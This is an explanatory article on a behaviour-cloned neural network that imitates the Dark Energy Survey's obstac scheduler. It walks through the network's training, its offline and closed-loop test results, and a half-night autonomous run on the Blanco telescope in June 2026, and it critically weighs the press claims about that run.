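| Patch C in r | 3° | 1.05 | 2.5 | Removed |

Patch C has the highest score, but DES has already finished every r exposure there, so the program removes it from the list before comparing the rest. This step, called masking, removes any pairing of a patch and a filter that contains no unfinished field. The list of available actions therefore changes through the night.

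A function called softmax then turns the remaining scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of action a = e^(score of a) / sum of e^(score) over all available actions

Patch A in g has a score of 2.0, and e^2.0 is 7.39. The other two available candidates give e^1.8 = 6.05 and e^1.0 = 2.72. The three values add up to 16.16, so the probability of choosing patch A in g is 7.39 / 16.16, or about 0.46. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged.

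The program always takes the most probable action, which here is patch A in g. It passes over patch B even though that patch is low in the west and will soon be out of reach. Unlike obstac, which discarded fields one criterion at a time, the network combines all the factors into a single score, so a short slew can make up for a lack of urgency.

The program then chooses a field within the patch by estimating the score at each field's exact position from the scores at the patch centres. Suppose patch A contains two fields that still need a g exposure. One lies a third of the way from the centre of the patch to the centre of its eastern neighbour, which has a g score of 1.9. The other lies a third of the way to the centre of its western neighbour, which has a g score of 1.2. Linear interpolation between the centres would give the eastern field 1.97 and the western field 1.73, so the telescope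 would observe the eastern one.

Hur and colleagues apply the same idea as in the toy case, but with a smooth surface instead of straight lines. Each patch centre adds a term that depends on the fifth power of its distance from the field, and the sizes of these terms are set so that the surface passes exactly through the known scores. With this interpolation, the network doesn't have to handle each survey's particular list of fields, which enters only through the mask, the completion figures and this last step.

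After each exposure, the process repeats with new inputs. The network doesn't compare how the night would end under different sequences of exposures. Any foresight must come from inputs such as the time until a patch sets, and from the choices of obstac, whose rules people had tuned for the whole season.

### How it learned to give those scores

The model's weights start out random, so its choices do too. Hur and colleagues adjusted the weights with behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. The expert here was obstac. Michael Bain and Claude Sammut described a framework for behaviour cloning in the 1990s.

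Training needs a number that says how badly a prediction missed. For this, Hur and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is

loss = −ln(probability that the network gave to the expert's action)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the network gives obstac's actual choice a probability of 1, the loss is zero. As that probability shrinks towards zero, the loss grows without limit. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 30,400 actions would have a loss of about 10.3.

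In the toy case, suppose the records show that obstac chose patch A in g. The network gave this choice a probability of 46 percent, so the loss is 0.78. If obstac instead chose patch A in r, the loss is 0.98. If it made the long slew to patch B, the loss is 1.78, because the network gave that choice only 17 percent.

The loss also determines how to correct the network. The correction to each candidate's score is 1 minus its probability if obstac chose it, and 0 minus its probability if it didn't. If obstac chose patch B, the score of patch B should go up by about 0.83 and the two scores for patch A should go down by about 0.46 and 0.37. Applying these changes in full would raise the probability of patch B from 17 to 41 percent. Training can't change the scores directly, so it makes small changes to the weights that push the scores in these directions. Because all patches share the weights,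 the scores of other patches that are about to set also rise a little.

The same mechanism also trains the network to follow limits that nobody wrote into it. The mask removes finished exposures but doesn't enforce obstac's airmass limit, so an unfinished field at airmass 1.8 remains a candidate. Each time obstac chooses something else, training lowers the score of that low patch of sky. After tens of thousands of examples, low patches should score badly without any rule against them. This should make the network unlikely to choose a wide-map field above airmass 1.4, but it doesn't rule out the choice as obstac's limit did.

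The network is trained with cross-entropy loss, so its probabilities describe how often obstac made each choice rather than how good the choice was. If obstac chose g and r equally often in the same conditions, the network minimizes its loss by giving each a probability of 50 percent. The loss on those examples then averages 0.69, and further training cannot lower it.

The loss also doesn't depend on how close the network's other candidates are to obstac's choice. If obstac chose patch A and the network gave it 20 percent, the loss is the same whether the other 80 percent went to a neighboring patch, which would produce almost the same image, or to one on the far side of the sky.

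The loss doesn't include t_eff, the measure of an exposure's useful depth, or any other measure of scientific value, so the network learned to copy obstac's poor choices along with its good ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much of a defined reward as possible, would need such a measure, whereas behaviour cloning needs only the records. Hur and colleagues chose behaviour cloning partly because it avoids building a resource-intensive simulated world to train in, but they acknowledge that the network learns only from situations that occur in the records.

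Training was quick. The software adjusted the weights after each batch of 1,024 examples, and one pass through the training data took 63 batches. The adjustments became smaller as training went on. Hur and colleagues stopped when the loss on the 68 validation nights no longer improved, because a network trained beyond that point tends to memorise its training nights. They also used the validation nights to select the final version.

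All this took about 30 minutes on one H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for data centres. The simulations behind obstac's rules ran on Fermilab's computing grid and the Open Science Grid, a shared network of research computers, as Neilsen and colleagues describe. The 30 minutes leaves out much of the work behind the model, because those simulations shaped the schedules it learned to copy, and obstac's rules had already taken years to develop.

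### Did anyone teach it about the Moon?

In the press release, Drlica-Wagner said the model had learned to schedule "without being explicitly taught" how moonlight and the atmosphere affect observations. This is true in the sense that the model received no rules and had to learn habits, such as avoiding the g filter in moonlight, from examples.

One of the trained model's inputs is the sky brightness in each filter, so it did not have to learn how moonlight spreads across the sky. The brightness comes from skybright, a program that contains a good deal of physics. Neilsen wrote it as a separate version of the sky model that he and his colleagues had developed for obstac.

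The model treats the atmosphere's own glow as coming from a thin shell high above the ground. To this it adds moonlight, which scatters both off the gas in the air and off aerosols, the tiny particles of dust and haze. For the moonlight, the formula has the form

brightness ∝ (c_gas × f_gas(ρ) + c_aerosol × f_aerosol(ρ)) × p × T

where ρ is the angle between the Moon and the telescope's pointing, p depends on the Moon's phase, and T accounts for the light that the air absorbs on the way. The constants c_gas and c_aerosol set the strength of each kind of scattering, and Neilsen and colleagues fitted them to past measurements.

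The two f functions describe how the scattered light spreads over the sky. For gas,

f_gas(ρ) = ¾ × (1 + cos² ρ)

The gas scattering function is 1.31 at 30 degrees from the Moon and 0.75 at 90 degrees, so scattering falls by less than half between them. The aerosol function is much more concentrated around the Moon. Its shape depends on a parameter for how strongly the particles scatter light forwards. With an illustrative value of 0.8, scattering falls by a factor of about 29 over the same 60 degrees. The gas function matters most in the bluer filters and the aerosol function in the redder ones.

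Neilsen and colleagues simplified the physics. They left out the lights of the nearby towns of La Serena and Vicuña, sunlight reflected by dust between the planets, and the fading of the atmosphere's own glow during the night, and they treated twilight only roughly. Even so, the predictions for cloudless DES exposures were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 magnitudes outside twilight, or about 20 to 30 percent in brightness, and by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitudes in twilight.

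A network with these predictions can learn to save dark time for the bluer filters without working out how the Moon's phase and height affect the colour of scattered light. When the predicted g sky was close to its darkest, obstac usually picked one of the bluer filters, and when it was far brighter, obstac almost never picked g. Because obstac used the same kind of prediction to rule out exposures, the network receives one of the numbers behind the decisions it copies.

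Hur and colleagues list the predicted sky brightness among the inputs that describe the whole situation, with one value per filter rather than one per patch of sky. To judge how moonlight affects a particular patch, the network has to combine that value with the patch's distance from the Moon. They don't report results for a version trained without the skybright predictions, which would show how much the model depends on them. Another group could test this with the public training code.

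Training compared each of the network's predictions with obstac's choice, without using any measure of the resulting image's quality. The network therefore learned how obstac responded to moonlight, and if obstac had been too cautious about the Moon, the network would have learned to be too cautious as well. Drlica-Wagner was also generous to the network when he spoke of how the Moon and the air affect the quality of observations.

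## How closely does it match the schedules it learned from?

Hur and colleagues tested the trained network in two ways on the 68 nights they had held back. In the single-step test, the network made one choice at a time from recorded situations. In the closed-loop test, it scheduled whole simulated nights, so each choice determined the situation it faced next. The network copied obstac well in the single-step test and noticeably less well in the closed-loop test. It rarely makes long slews, and this flaw seems to cause most of the difference.

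### One choice at a time

For each of the 7,978 recorded exposures, Hur and colleagues gave the network the inputs from just before obstac made its choice, then compared the two choices. The next comparison started from where obstac had actually pointed the telescope, regardless of what the network had picked.

The network picked the same filter as obstac 61.4 percent of the time, about three times as often as random guessing among five filters. It picked the same patch of sky 24.3 percent of the time, more than a thousand times as often as random guessing among 6,080 patches. Its choice was within 5 degrees of obstac's field 81.3 percent of the time, and the median distance was 2.08 degrees, about the width of the camera's view.

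Random guessing is easy to beat, though. Most of obstac's slews were shorter than about 2 degrees, so a rule that took any field within 2 degrees of the current pointing would land within 4 degrees of obstac's choice most of the time, without any information about the Moon, the seeing or the survey's progress. The 81.3 percent is mostly evidence that the network learned to choose nearby fields. The filter score may have a similar weakness. If obstac tended to take several exposures in a row through the same filter, a rule that kept the current filter would also do well. Hur and colleagues don't report how such rules would score.

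The averages over all these choices are more informative:

| Average per exposure | Network | obstac |
|---|---|---|
| Airmass | 1.189 | 1.190 |
| Distance from the Moon | 92.7° | 92.8° |
| t_eff (useful depth) | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Slew | 1.65° | 4.72° |

The network's choices were as good as obstac's by the first three measures, but its average slew was about a third as long. Since most of obstac's slews were short too, a minority of long ones must explain the difference. For example, if nine slews out of ten were 1.5 degrees and the tenth was 34 degrees, the average would be 4.75 degrees.

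### Why a good copy can miss most of the time

A network can schedule well and still match obstac's patch only a quarter of the time. Suppose that it is a moonless hour, that g and r suit the conditions equally well, and that four neighbouring patches all need exposures in both filters, so any of the eight combinations would do the survey no harm. If obstac's choice depends on something missing from the network's inputs, such as the tiling number, even the best possible network can do no better than chance. It will match the filter half the time, the patch a quarter of the time, and both one time in eight.

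This excuse holds only if the real misses are harmless too, and there is decent evidence that many are. The filter disagreements were concentrated in two pairs, g with r and z with Y, which obstac often used interchangeably. The Moon's height when the network chose each filter also closely matched the records, whereas a network that confused g with z would have scheduled blue exposures under a bright Moon.

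Hur and colleagues also compared the full distributions of values. This is a stricter check than comparing averages, because a schedule with half its fields too high in the sky and half too low could still have the right average airmass. The network's distributions of airmass, hour angle, distance from the Moon and t_eff matched obstac's, and only the slews differed clearly.

However, the single-step test can't show how the missing long slews would affect a whole night. When obstac made a long slew that the network would have missed, the next comparison still began where that slew ended, so the miss didn't carry over into later comparisons.

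### A whole night without corrections

In the closed-loop test, Hur and colleagues started each of the 68 nights with obstac's first exposure and let the network choose the rest. A simulator moved the telescope and updated the record of finished fields according to those choices. On every night, the network's schedule diverged from obstac's early and never matched it again, so Hur and colleagues could not compare the two exposure by exposure and did so night by night instead. They left out one night on which obstac had taken too few exposures.

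The simulator doesn't model interruptions for bad weather or other projects. Hur and colleagues treated any gap of more than five minutes in the records as an interruption, because the longest slew takes only about four minutes. They then removed the exposures that the network had scheduled during those gaps, so that the network's average would cover only times when obstac was observing.

Nobody ever took the exposures that the network scheduled, so there are no images in which to measure the seeing or the sky brightness. Hur and colleagues estimated how good each exposure would have been from measurements the camera made that night while following obstac's schedule.

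To estimate the seeing, they first remove the 0.45 arcseconds of blur that the telescope and camera add to the star images. Independent sources of blur add as squares, so they subtract the square of 0.45 from the square of the measured width and take the square root. They convert the result to its value for the i filter and a telescope pointing straight up, interpolate between exposures to the time of the imagined exposure, and then convert to that exposure's airmass and filter.

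Suppose obstac took an i exposure at airmass 1.1 with images 1.00 arcsecond wide, and the network would have taken one at the same moment at airmass 1.3:

- Without the instrument's share, the width is √(1.00² − 0.45²) = 0.89 arcseconds.
- The 3/5 power law for airmass gives a value overhead of 0.89 / 1.1^(3/5) = 0.84.
- At airmass 1.3 it is 0.84 × 1.3^(3/5) = 0.99.
- With the instrument's share back in, the width is √(0.99² + 0.45²) = 1.08 arcseconds.

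The seeing factor in t_eff is then (0.9 / 1.08)², or about 0.69.

Hur and colleagues estimate the sky brightness at the new pointing by taking the skybright program's prediction and correcting it for the program's error at around that time. If skybright predicts a sky 0.3 magnitudes brighter than dark, and the camera has been measuring skies 0.1 magnitudes brighter than predicted, they use 0.4 magnitudes. The sky factor is then 10^(−0.4 × 0.4), or 0.69.

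The last factor is the light that the atmosphere removes, in magnitudes:

Δm = k × (X − 1) + c

Here X is the airmass, k is the dimming per unit of airmass in clear air, and c is the dimming by cloud at that moment. Hur and colleagues count a Δm of up to 0.2 magnitudes as clear sky, and above that they use η² = 10^(−0.8 × (Δm − 0.2)). If k is 0.1 and c is 0.3 magnitudes, Δm is 0.33 and η² is 0.79. Multiplying the three factors gives the imagined exposure a t_eff of about 0.37.

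### How far to trust the estimates

Hur and colleagues checked the method on exposures that obstac did take, estimating the t_eff of each one from the night's other exposures and comparing the estimate with the measured value. The estimates were too low by 0.003 on average, with a typical scatter of 0.064. Since the average t_eff was 0.672, an individual estimate is typically off by about 10%, but the average is off by less than 0.5%. The bias also didn't change with airmass. The network observed at higher airmass than obstac, so a bias that varied with airmass would have distorted the comparison between the two.

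The check is easier than the real task, though. When Hur and colleagues leave out one of obstac's exposures, the ones just before and after it are usually only a couple of degrees away, but the network's hypothetical exposure may be on the other side of the sky.

Formulas can convert the seeing and moonlight where obstac was pointing into values for where the network points. No such formula exists for cloud, so Hur and colleagues treat the whole sky as equally cloudy. If obstac was observing in a clear eastern sky while cloud covered the west, the network's western exposures count as clear. If obstac was observing through the cloud, the network loses credit for exposures elsewhere that would have been fine.

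These errors could cancel out over many nights, since neither scheduler could deliberately avoid cloud. The assumption therefore makes the comparison less certain without obviously favouring either scheduler. But the test can't measure how much a scheduler could gain by avoiding cloud, as an observer looking at the sky might well do.

### A loss that grows through the night

The network's exposures had an average t_eff 6.9 ± 3.4 percent below obstac's. The gap was undetectable at the start of the night and grew to about 13 percent by the end. The network's average airmass was about the same as obstac's at the start of the night and about 9 percent higher by the end.

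The uncertainty comes from a method called the jackknife. Hur and colleagues leave out one night, recalculate the result from the rest, and repeat this for every night. If θ_i is the result without night i, θ_mean is the average of these results and n is the number of nights, the standard error is

SE = √( ((n − 1) / n) × Σ (θ_i − θ_mean)² )

Any two of the recalculated results share 65 of the 67 nights, so they differ very little and the formula has to scale up their spread. The calculation treats each night as a unit, as the training split does, because exposures from one night are too alike to count as independent.

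Hur and colleagues don't say whether the 3.4 is one standard error or half the width of a 95 percent interval, although they say the bands in their graphs show 95 percent intervals. If it is a standard error, the 95 percent interval for the loss runs from about 0.2 to 13.6 percent, which barely excludes zero. If it is half the width, the interval runs from 3.5 to 10.3 percent. The network is probably worse than obstac either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

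The extra airmass is enough to explain the loss, without the network also mishandling the Moon or choosing the wrong filters. Raising obstac's average airmass of 1.19 by 9 percent gives about 1.30. Under the approximation from Neilsen and colleagues, that increase lowers t_eff by about 17 percent on a clear, moonless night, a little more than the 13 percent that Hur and colleagues found. The whole distribution of t_eff shifted downwards, so the loss wasn't caused by a few terrible exposures.

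If the survey took the same number of exposures, a loss of 6.9 percent would equal about 40 of the 577 nights that DES used. That might understate the loss over a full season, because each simulated night began from the situation in obstac's records. The network never started a night from the results of its own choices the night before, or from a map that it had been filling in unevenly for months.

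### How small errors can add up

Hur and colleagues see the growing deficit as a sign of compounding error, a known weakness of behaviour cloning. A network trained on an expert's records learns what to do in the situations the expert encountered. A mistake may lead it into a situation the expert would have avoided, where it has few examples to go on and is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get:

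J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T² × ε

J is the total cost of following a policy for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π* is the expert's policy and π is the copy. The error rate ε is how often the copy differs from the expert in situations the expert reached.

The square arises because a longer task gives the copy more chances to go wrong and more steps to lose when it does. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives this intuition, which is easiest to follow for a copy that never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is ε × (1 − ε)^(t − 1), and the copy then loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total.

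With one mistake per thousand choices, such a copy loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a 200-step task. If it could recover immediately from each mistake, it would lose only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

Ross and colleagues point out that the T² limit is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow this fast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no other learning method can avoid the quadratic growth.

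A night in the data has about 116 exposures, so its total loss can't exceed 116. When the error rate is above 1 in 116, or about 0.9 percent, T² × ε is larger than that maximum and the formula is uninformative. The network missed obstac's patch 75.7 percent of the time, for which the formula gives 116² × 0.757, or about 10,200.

More importantly, the 75.7 percent isn't a useful error rate. The formula treats every difference from the expert as a potential disaster, but picking a neighboring patch usually doesn't hurt the survey. The formula should count only the choices that made the schedule worse, and checking whether each choice matches obstac's patch doesn't show which ones those are.

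A telescope's scheduling mistakes are also fairly easy to correct. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is at most u × T × ε, where T is the length of the task and u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. The Blanco telescope can reach any part of the sky in about four minutes, so obstac could have corrected a bad pointing in roughly the time taken by two exposures.

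This version of the formula can't predict the network's loss either. Its ε is the error rate in situations that the copy itself gets into, and the records don't show what obstac would have chosen there. The theory gives a good reason to expect some drift, but its size had to come from the simulated nights.

### Why the telescope stayed too long in the west

Hur and colleagues attribute the drift more specifically to the network's few long slews. It made equally few in both tests, but this didn't cause drift in the single-step test because obstac's records kept moving the telescope to a new part of the sky. Nothing did this in the closed-loop test, so the telescope tended to stay with a group of fields as they sank in the west. The hour angles fit this explanation, since they matched obstac's in the single-step test and shifted towards setting fields in the closed-loop test.

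This resembles the problem Neilsen and colleagues described for a scheduler that always takes the shortest slew. obstac avoided it by taking small steps east and following rules that made it leave a region when necessary. The network had many examples of this behaviour, so why didn't it learn to do the same?

In a way it did. On the recorded situations, the network's probabilities implied almost the same mix of short and long slews as obstac's. The trouble starts when the program takes the single most probable action. Here is an invented case in which the current region is getting low:

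| Possible choice | Number of patches | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest patch | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Other nearby patches | 3 | 8% | 24% |
| Distant patches | 40 | 1.5% | 60% |

The network gives a 60 percent chance that obstac would leave the region, which may be exactly right. But it can't predict which of the many distant patches obstac would pick, so it gives none of them more than 1.5 percent. The program therefore picks the nearest patch, which has 16 percent. If the 60 percent estimate is right, obstac would leave the region in about sixty of a hundred situations like this one, while the program would stay every time.

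The program may still stay after a few more exposures. Suppose the region is even lower by then, and the chance of leaving has risen to 80 percent. That 80 percent is spread over the same 40 patches, so each gets 2 percent. The four nearby patches share the remaining 20 percent, so each gets 5 percent and the program stays again. It will leave only when the nearby patches have no unfinished fields left, or when each one is less probable than the best distant patch.

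So the training may have worked better than the schedules suggest, and the last step may have discarded some of what the network had learned. Drawing actions at random according to their probabilities would bring back the long slews, but it would also occasionally select a patch with a low probability. Hur and colleagues describe their checks on this point as preliminary. They don't report a closed-loop test with randomly drawn actions, which would show fairly directly whether the last step is the main cause of the drift.

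### Depth and evenness

The average t_eff of an exposure doesn't show whether a schedule covers the map, so Hur and colleagues add up the t_eff of all the exposures each field received on the test nights, counting unvisited fields as zero. The average of these totals measures depth. Their standard deviation divided by that average measures unevenness, so a lower value is better.

If each field in a map of four has a total of 1, the average is 1 and the unevenness is 0. If one field has a total of 4 and the other three are blank, the telescope has collected just as much depth and the average is still 1, but the unevenness is 1.73.

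Hur and colleagues compared the network with obstac and with two simple rules. Both rules pick a filter at random and consider only fields that still need an exposure through it and are below airmass 1.8. One rule then chooses one of these fields at random, and the other chooses the nearest.

The network collected about 50 percent more depth than the random rule and covered the map much more evenly than the nearest-field rule. It collected about as much depth as obstac but spread it less evenly. The shortage of long slews probably contributes to this unevenness, because a telescope that rarely leaves a region keeps adding depth to the same part of the map.

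The network matched obstac's total depth even though its exposures were each worth about 7 percent less. Shorter slews may be part of the reason, because they leave time for more exposures. The telescope covers 100 degrees in about four minutes, so the 3 degrees that the network saved on an average slew would take about 7 seconds, or 6 percent of the two minutes that each exposure needs. This is a rough estimate, and the real saving could be smaller because the camera's readout already overlaps with part of the slewing time. But it suggests that 6.9 percent may overstate how much total depth the network lost by favoring short slews. The loss of evenness is clearer, and DES cared a great deal about evenness.

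In their measure of evenness, Hur and colleagues count each field's exposures through all filters together, so a field with five z exposures and none in g can look finished. They acknowledge that the balance between filters matters and plan to consider it in later work.

Beating the two simple rules is also weak evidence of skill. Choosing filters at random means trying g or r two times in five even under a bright Moon. The looser airmass limit also hurts, since more than a third of the sky below airmass 1.8 lies beyond the 1.4 that obstac allowed. A short rule that any astronomer could write, such as using the redder filters in moonlight and taking the unfinished field nearest the meridian, would be much harder to beat. So would a rule that always took the exposure with the highest predicted t_eff. If either came close to the network's performance, there would be less reason to train a network.

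Weak comparisons are common in this field. *DeepSurveySim* (2023) describes a lack of benchmark data and easy-to-use software for comparing telescope schedulers, and offers a simulator with three example surveys. Hur and colleagues have a strong reference in obstac, which ran a real survey for six seasons. The comparison with obstac matters most, and it shows that the network copies obstac well for a single exposure but somewhat less well by the end of the night.

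## What happened on the night of 24 June 2026, and what did people still do?

The trained network scheduled the Blanco telescope for the second half of the night of 24 June 2026. Hur and colleagues report that it ran from 4:48 to 10:00 UTC and chose 149 exposures with an average t_eff of 0.75. A simulation of the same night gave almost the same result. The run went well, but it lasted only half a night, in good weather, and neither obstac nor an astronomer scheduled the same hours for comparison.

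### Five hours on the sky

Chile was four hours behind UTC, so the run lasted from 00:48 to 06:00 local time. For 23 June, time.tz's *Sunrise & Sunset Times in La Serena, Chile* (2026) gives sunset at 17:53 and sunrise at 07:40 in La Serena, near the observatory. The middle of the night was therefore at about 00:47, almost exactly when the network took over. The network finished about 15 minutes before the sky began to brighten.

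The camera took 149 exposures in 5.2 hours, or one about every 126 seconds, which is close to the pace of DES. The paper doesn't give the exposure times. If each exposure lasted 90 seconds, like most DES exposures, and the gaps were the minimum 27 seconds, the exposures and gaps together took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. That would leave about 21 minutes for longer slews and interruptions, so the telescope can't have stood idle for long.

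The exposures were in g, r, i and z. None were in Y, the fifth filter in the training data. Perhaps nothing on the list needed a Y exposure, or perhaps the network always chose another filter over Y.

The standard deviation of t_eff was 0.26, which is the spread among exposures, not the uncertainty in the average. If the values followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them were between 0.49 and 1.01. At the average of 0.75, a 90-second exposure is equivalent to about 68 seconds in nominal conditions.

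The 68 DES test nights had a lower average, 0.672. But Hur and colleagues describe the June weather as particularly good for the season, and clear, steady air raises t_eff however the fields are chosen. The higher average in June therefore doesn't show that the network scheduled better than obstac had during DES.

The June run was harder than the earlier tests in one respect, because DES observed from August to February, so the network had never trained on a June night. When the run began, the centre of the Milky Way was almost overhead, and the western part of the DES map was still rising in the south-east. The telescope could have observed DES fields, other fields or a mixture, and the paper doesn't name the scientific programme. If the list included fields outside the DES map, the run also tested whether the network can schedule observations of parts of the sky that DES never photographed.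 The deployment data that Hur and colleagues published with the paper may settle some of these details.

### The same night in the simulator

After the run, Hur and colleagues replayed the night in their simulator. They used the same version of the network, the same list of candidate fields and the seeing the camera had measured throughout the night. The simulator itself calculated how long each slew took, when each exposure started and which fields were still unfinished.

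The replay observed the same number of fields as the telescope and included 92 percent of the field–filter pairs that the telescope had observed. If the telescope never repeated a pair, that is about 137 of 149 pairs. The average t_eff was 0.75 in both cases, to two decimal places. The running averages also stayed close throughout the night, so the match at the end didn't come from early and late errors cancelling out.

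Small timing differences may explain why the replay didn't match completely. The network always takes the highest-scoring action, so identical inputs produce identical choices. But a real slew may take a few seconds longer than the simulated one, which slightly changes every airmass at the next decision. When two patches of sky have nearly equal scores, this change can reverse their order. The field the network skips stays on the list, and the network often returns to it later. This would explain how two schedules can differ in many individual steps and still cover mostly the same fields.

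The 92 percent overlap in fields is better evidence than the matching averages that the simulator's timing was close to the real telescope's, because errors in the slew times would have built up over 149 choices. The two averages could not differ much, since Hur and colleagues estimated the replay's t_eff from conditions the camera measured on the same night, and the replay mostly chose the same fields and filters.

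In the closed-loop test on DES nights, the network's exposures were worth 6.9 percent less than obstac's, which could have been due to a faulty simulator rather than poor choices. Hur and colleagues argue that the June replay result makes a faulty simulator less likely. This is reasonable for clear nights, but the result is weak evidence for cloudy ones, where the simulator assumes that cloud covers the whole sky evenly. Some of the DES test nights probably had cloud.

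The replay also can't reveal consistent scheduling mistakes by the network, because the same network made both schedules. If it had kept the telescope in the west too long, it would have done the same in the simulator, and the averages would still have matched.

According to Hur and colleagues, the network was free to make long slews or observe at high airmass but consistently chose reasonable targets with a high t_eff. Avoiding high airmass is good, but avoiding long slews may not be, since making too few of them seems to have caused the drift on the simulated DES nights. The paper gives no slew lengths or hour angles for the June run, so it's hard to tell whether the same drift occurred.

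Running a different scheduler over the same hours with the same list of fields would be a fairer test of the network's choices. Hur and colleagues don't report how even their two simple rules would have done on 24 June.

### Connecting the network to the telescope

The trained network only outputs scores, so the group also had to write the software needed to use it on the 4-metre telescope. Hur and colleagues describe this software as a modular framework that connects a scheduler to the telescope's control system and to its telemetry, the measurements that the telescope and camera record as they work.

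Before each decision, the framework gathers the latest measurements for the network. Afterwards it passes the chosen field and filter to the control system.

With roughly 50,000 weights and 6,080 patches of sky, one decision takes about 300 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Getting fresh and correct measurements is probably harder than the calculation. For example, if the record of finished exposures stopped updating, the network could keep choosing a field that the telescope had already observed.

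Hur and colleagues had built the training data from the observatory's own telemetry database, so the network learned from the same kinds of measurements it received during the run. This probably helped, since a network trained only on simulated nights might have had more trouble with the real telescope.

Any program that accepts the same information and returns a field and a filter could replace the network in the framework. Chichura said in the University of Chicago's release that the group wanted to be able to swap in more sophisticated models. They could also swap in a simpler one, such as a short set of written rules, and compare it with the network on the real telescope.

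Chichura had previously installed machine-learning models on the control system of the South Pole Telescope, according to *Research*, a page on his website. The telescope's structure bends slightly in extreme Antarctic weather, which makes it point a little off target. He trained the models on readings from the telescope's sensors to predict and correct these errors as they arose. In tests on the telescope, they reduced the average pointing error by more than 30 percent. Unlike the network on the Blanco telescope, these models did not choose the targets.

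### Who did what

The network could make choices only after people had obtained the telescope time and drawn up a list of fields. NOIRLab's *Proposal Statistics by Telescope* (2026) lists 20 proposals for the Blanco telescope in the observatory's first semester of 2026. They asked for about 60 nights in total, and new requests received 28.65, so astronomers requested about 2.1 nights for every one available.

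An experiment that wasted half a night would therefore have taken time that other astronomers wanted. Hur noted that nobody can rerun a lost night and added that each decision had to be good enough to justify using a national facility. A simulated night is easy to repeat, but after a bad night on the telescope, the next chance to make the same observations may be months away.

The work on the night divided roughly as follows:

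| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the half-night | People |
| Drawing up the candidate fields | People |
| Choosing which version of the network to run | People, using the validation nights |
| Setting the length of each exposure | Not the network |
| Choosing the next field and filter | The network and the program around it |
| Moving the telescope and taking the image | The existing control system |
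| Stopping for bad weather or a fault | Not the network |

Two entries are marked "not the network" because the network only outputs scores for combinations of a patch and a filter. It can't lengthen an exposure, close the dome or decide that the night is too windy. People or other software must do these things, and the paper doesn't specify which.

Hur and colleagues call the run autonomous, which fairly describes how the network chose each target for five hours. The term doesn't cover how closely anyone was watching. Northwestern University credits Chichura, Hur and Damke with the deployment but doesn't describe what each of them did during the night. Hur and colleagues also don't say in the paper whether anyone could overrule the network, or whether anyone did. The run would be stronger evidence of reliability if people watched and never stepped in than if they removed a few bad choices.

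To an observer in the control room, the night may have felt much like a DES night ten years earlier, when obstac already automated most of the scheduling. Drlica-Wagner hopes that automating this work will leave astronomers more time for discovery. Compared with obstac, the network could save more work before a survey starts than during its nights, because nobody has to write and tune rules, provided that good records exist to learn from. It could also help projects that still plan their exposures by hand.

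### Two runs or one half-night?

The press releases say the system completed two successful observing runs during the spring and summer. The paper, published more than three months later, reports one deployment and lists the single night as a limitation.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The northern summer had begun by 24 June, so that half-night could be the summer run, and there could have been another run in the spring. The earlier run might have been a trial of the software or used a different version of the network. The paper includes no results from that run, so only the releases support the word "successful".

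Some accounts also made the runs sound bigger than they were. Darth Sahara described them as two full observing campaigns, and Universe Today as two real observing campaigns. Astronomers often use "campaign" for weeks or months of observing. The June run lasted 5.2 hours, while the DES records span 758 nights.

### Was there any weather to adapt to?

The University of Chicago's release says the system revised its schedule in real time as the weather and other conditions changed. Some news reports specifically mentioned cloud, although the network's inputs do not include a measurement of cloud.

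The good weather on 24 June makes this claim even harder to support, because on a clear night a scheduler that avoids cloud can make the same choices as one that ignores it. The run therefore can't show how the network would perform on a cloudy night, and Hur and colleagues say they need more nights, in other seasons and worse weather, to find out.

The network did receive recent measurements of the seeing, so its scores could have changed if the air became more turbulent during the night. However, the paper doesn't describe how much the seeing varied that night or whether it affected any choices. A second replay with the seeing held constant would be a simple way to check. If nearly all the choices stayed the same, the network had adapted very little to changes in the seeing.

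In April 2026, Chichura's website described adapting to changing weather as something the AI scheduler will do in the future. This fits the evidence so far better than the releases do. The website also said that he was applying reinforcement learning to the problem, but the network that ran in June had learned only by copying obstac.

### Moonlight for the first two hours

Moonset was a clearer change for the network to handle. time.now's *Moonrise, Moonset & Phases in Coquimbo, Chile* (2026) puts it at 02:56 on 24 June in Coquimbo, a port next to La Serena. The Moon was about 70 percent lit, which fits the dates in PAGASA's *Astronomical Events, June 2026*, an almanac from the Philippine weather service. Converted to UTC, those dates are 21 June for the first quarter and 29 June for the full Moon.

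The Moon was therefore up for about the first two hours and eight minutes of the run, and the last three hours were moonless. At the start it was roughly 26 degrees above the western horizon. Observatories often name a night after the date on which it began. If Hur and colleagues did so, the run took place one calendar day later and the Moon set at 03:53, about three hours into the run. The network would still have started in moonlight and finished in the dark.

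This is a useful test of scheduling, because a sensible program would mostly use the redder filters until the Moon set and save the g exposures for afterward. The network used both g and the redder filters that night, but the paper doesn't report when it used each one. The high average t_eff is weak evidence that the network took few g exposures in moonlight, since those would have scored badly.

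The test was also fairly easy. A 70 percent lit Moon gives only about a fifth as much light as a full Moon, and this one was already low in the sky. A poor choice of filter would have done much more harm a few nights later.

Even a perfect response to moonset would be a modest adaptation, because moonset can be predicted months ahead, and obstac also took the Moon into account. Reacting to unexpected cloud is harder.

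### Comparable to which human?

Drlica-Wagner thinks the system performs about as well as a human, and his long experience of surveys on this telescope gives his opinion some weight. But the June run didn't measure how the system compares with a human. It compared the network on the telescope with the same network in a simulator. No astronomer chose fields from the same list, either at the telescope that night or on paper afterwards.

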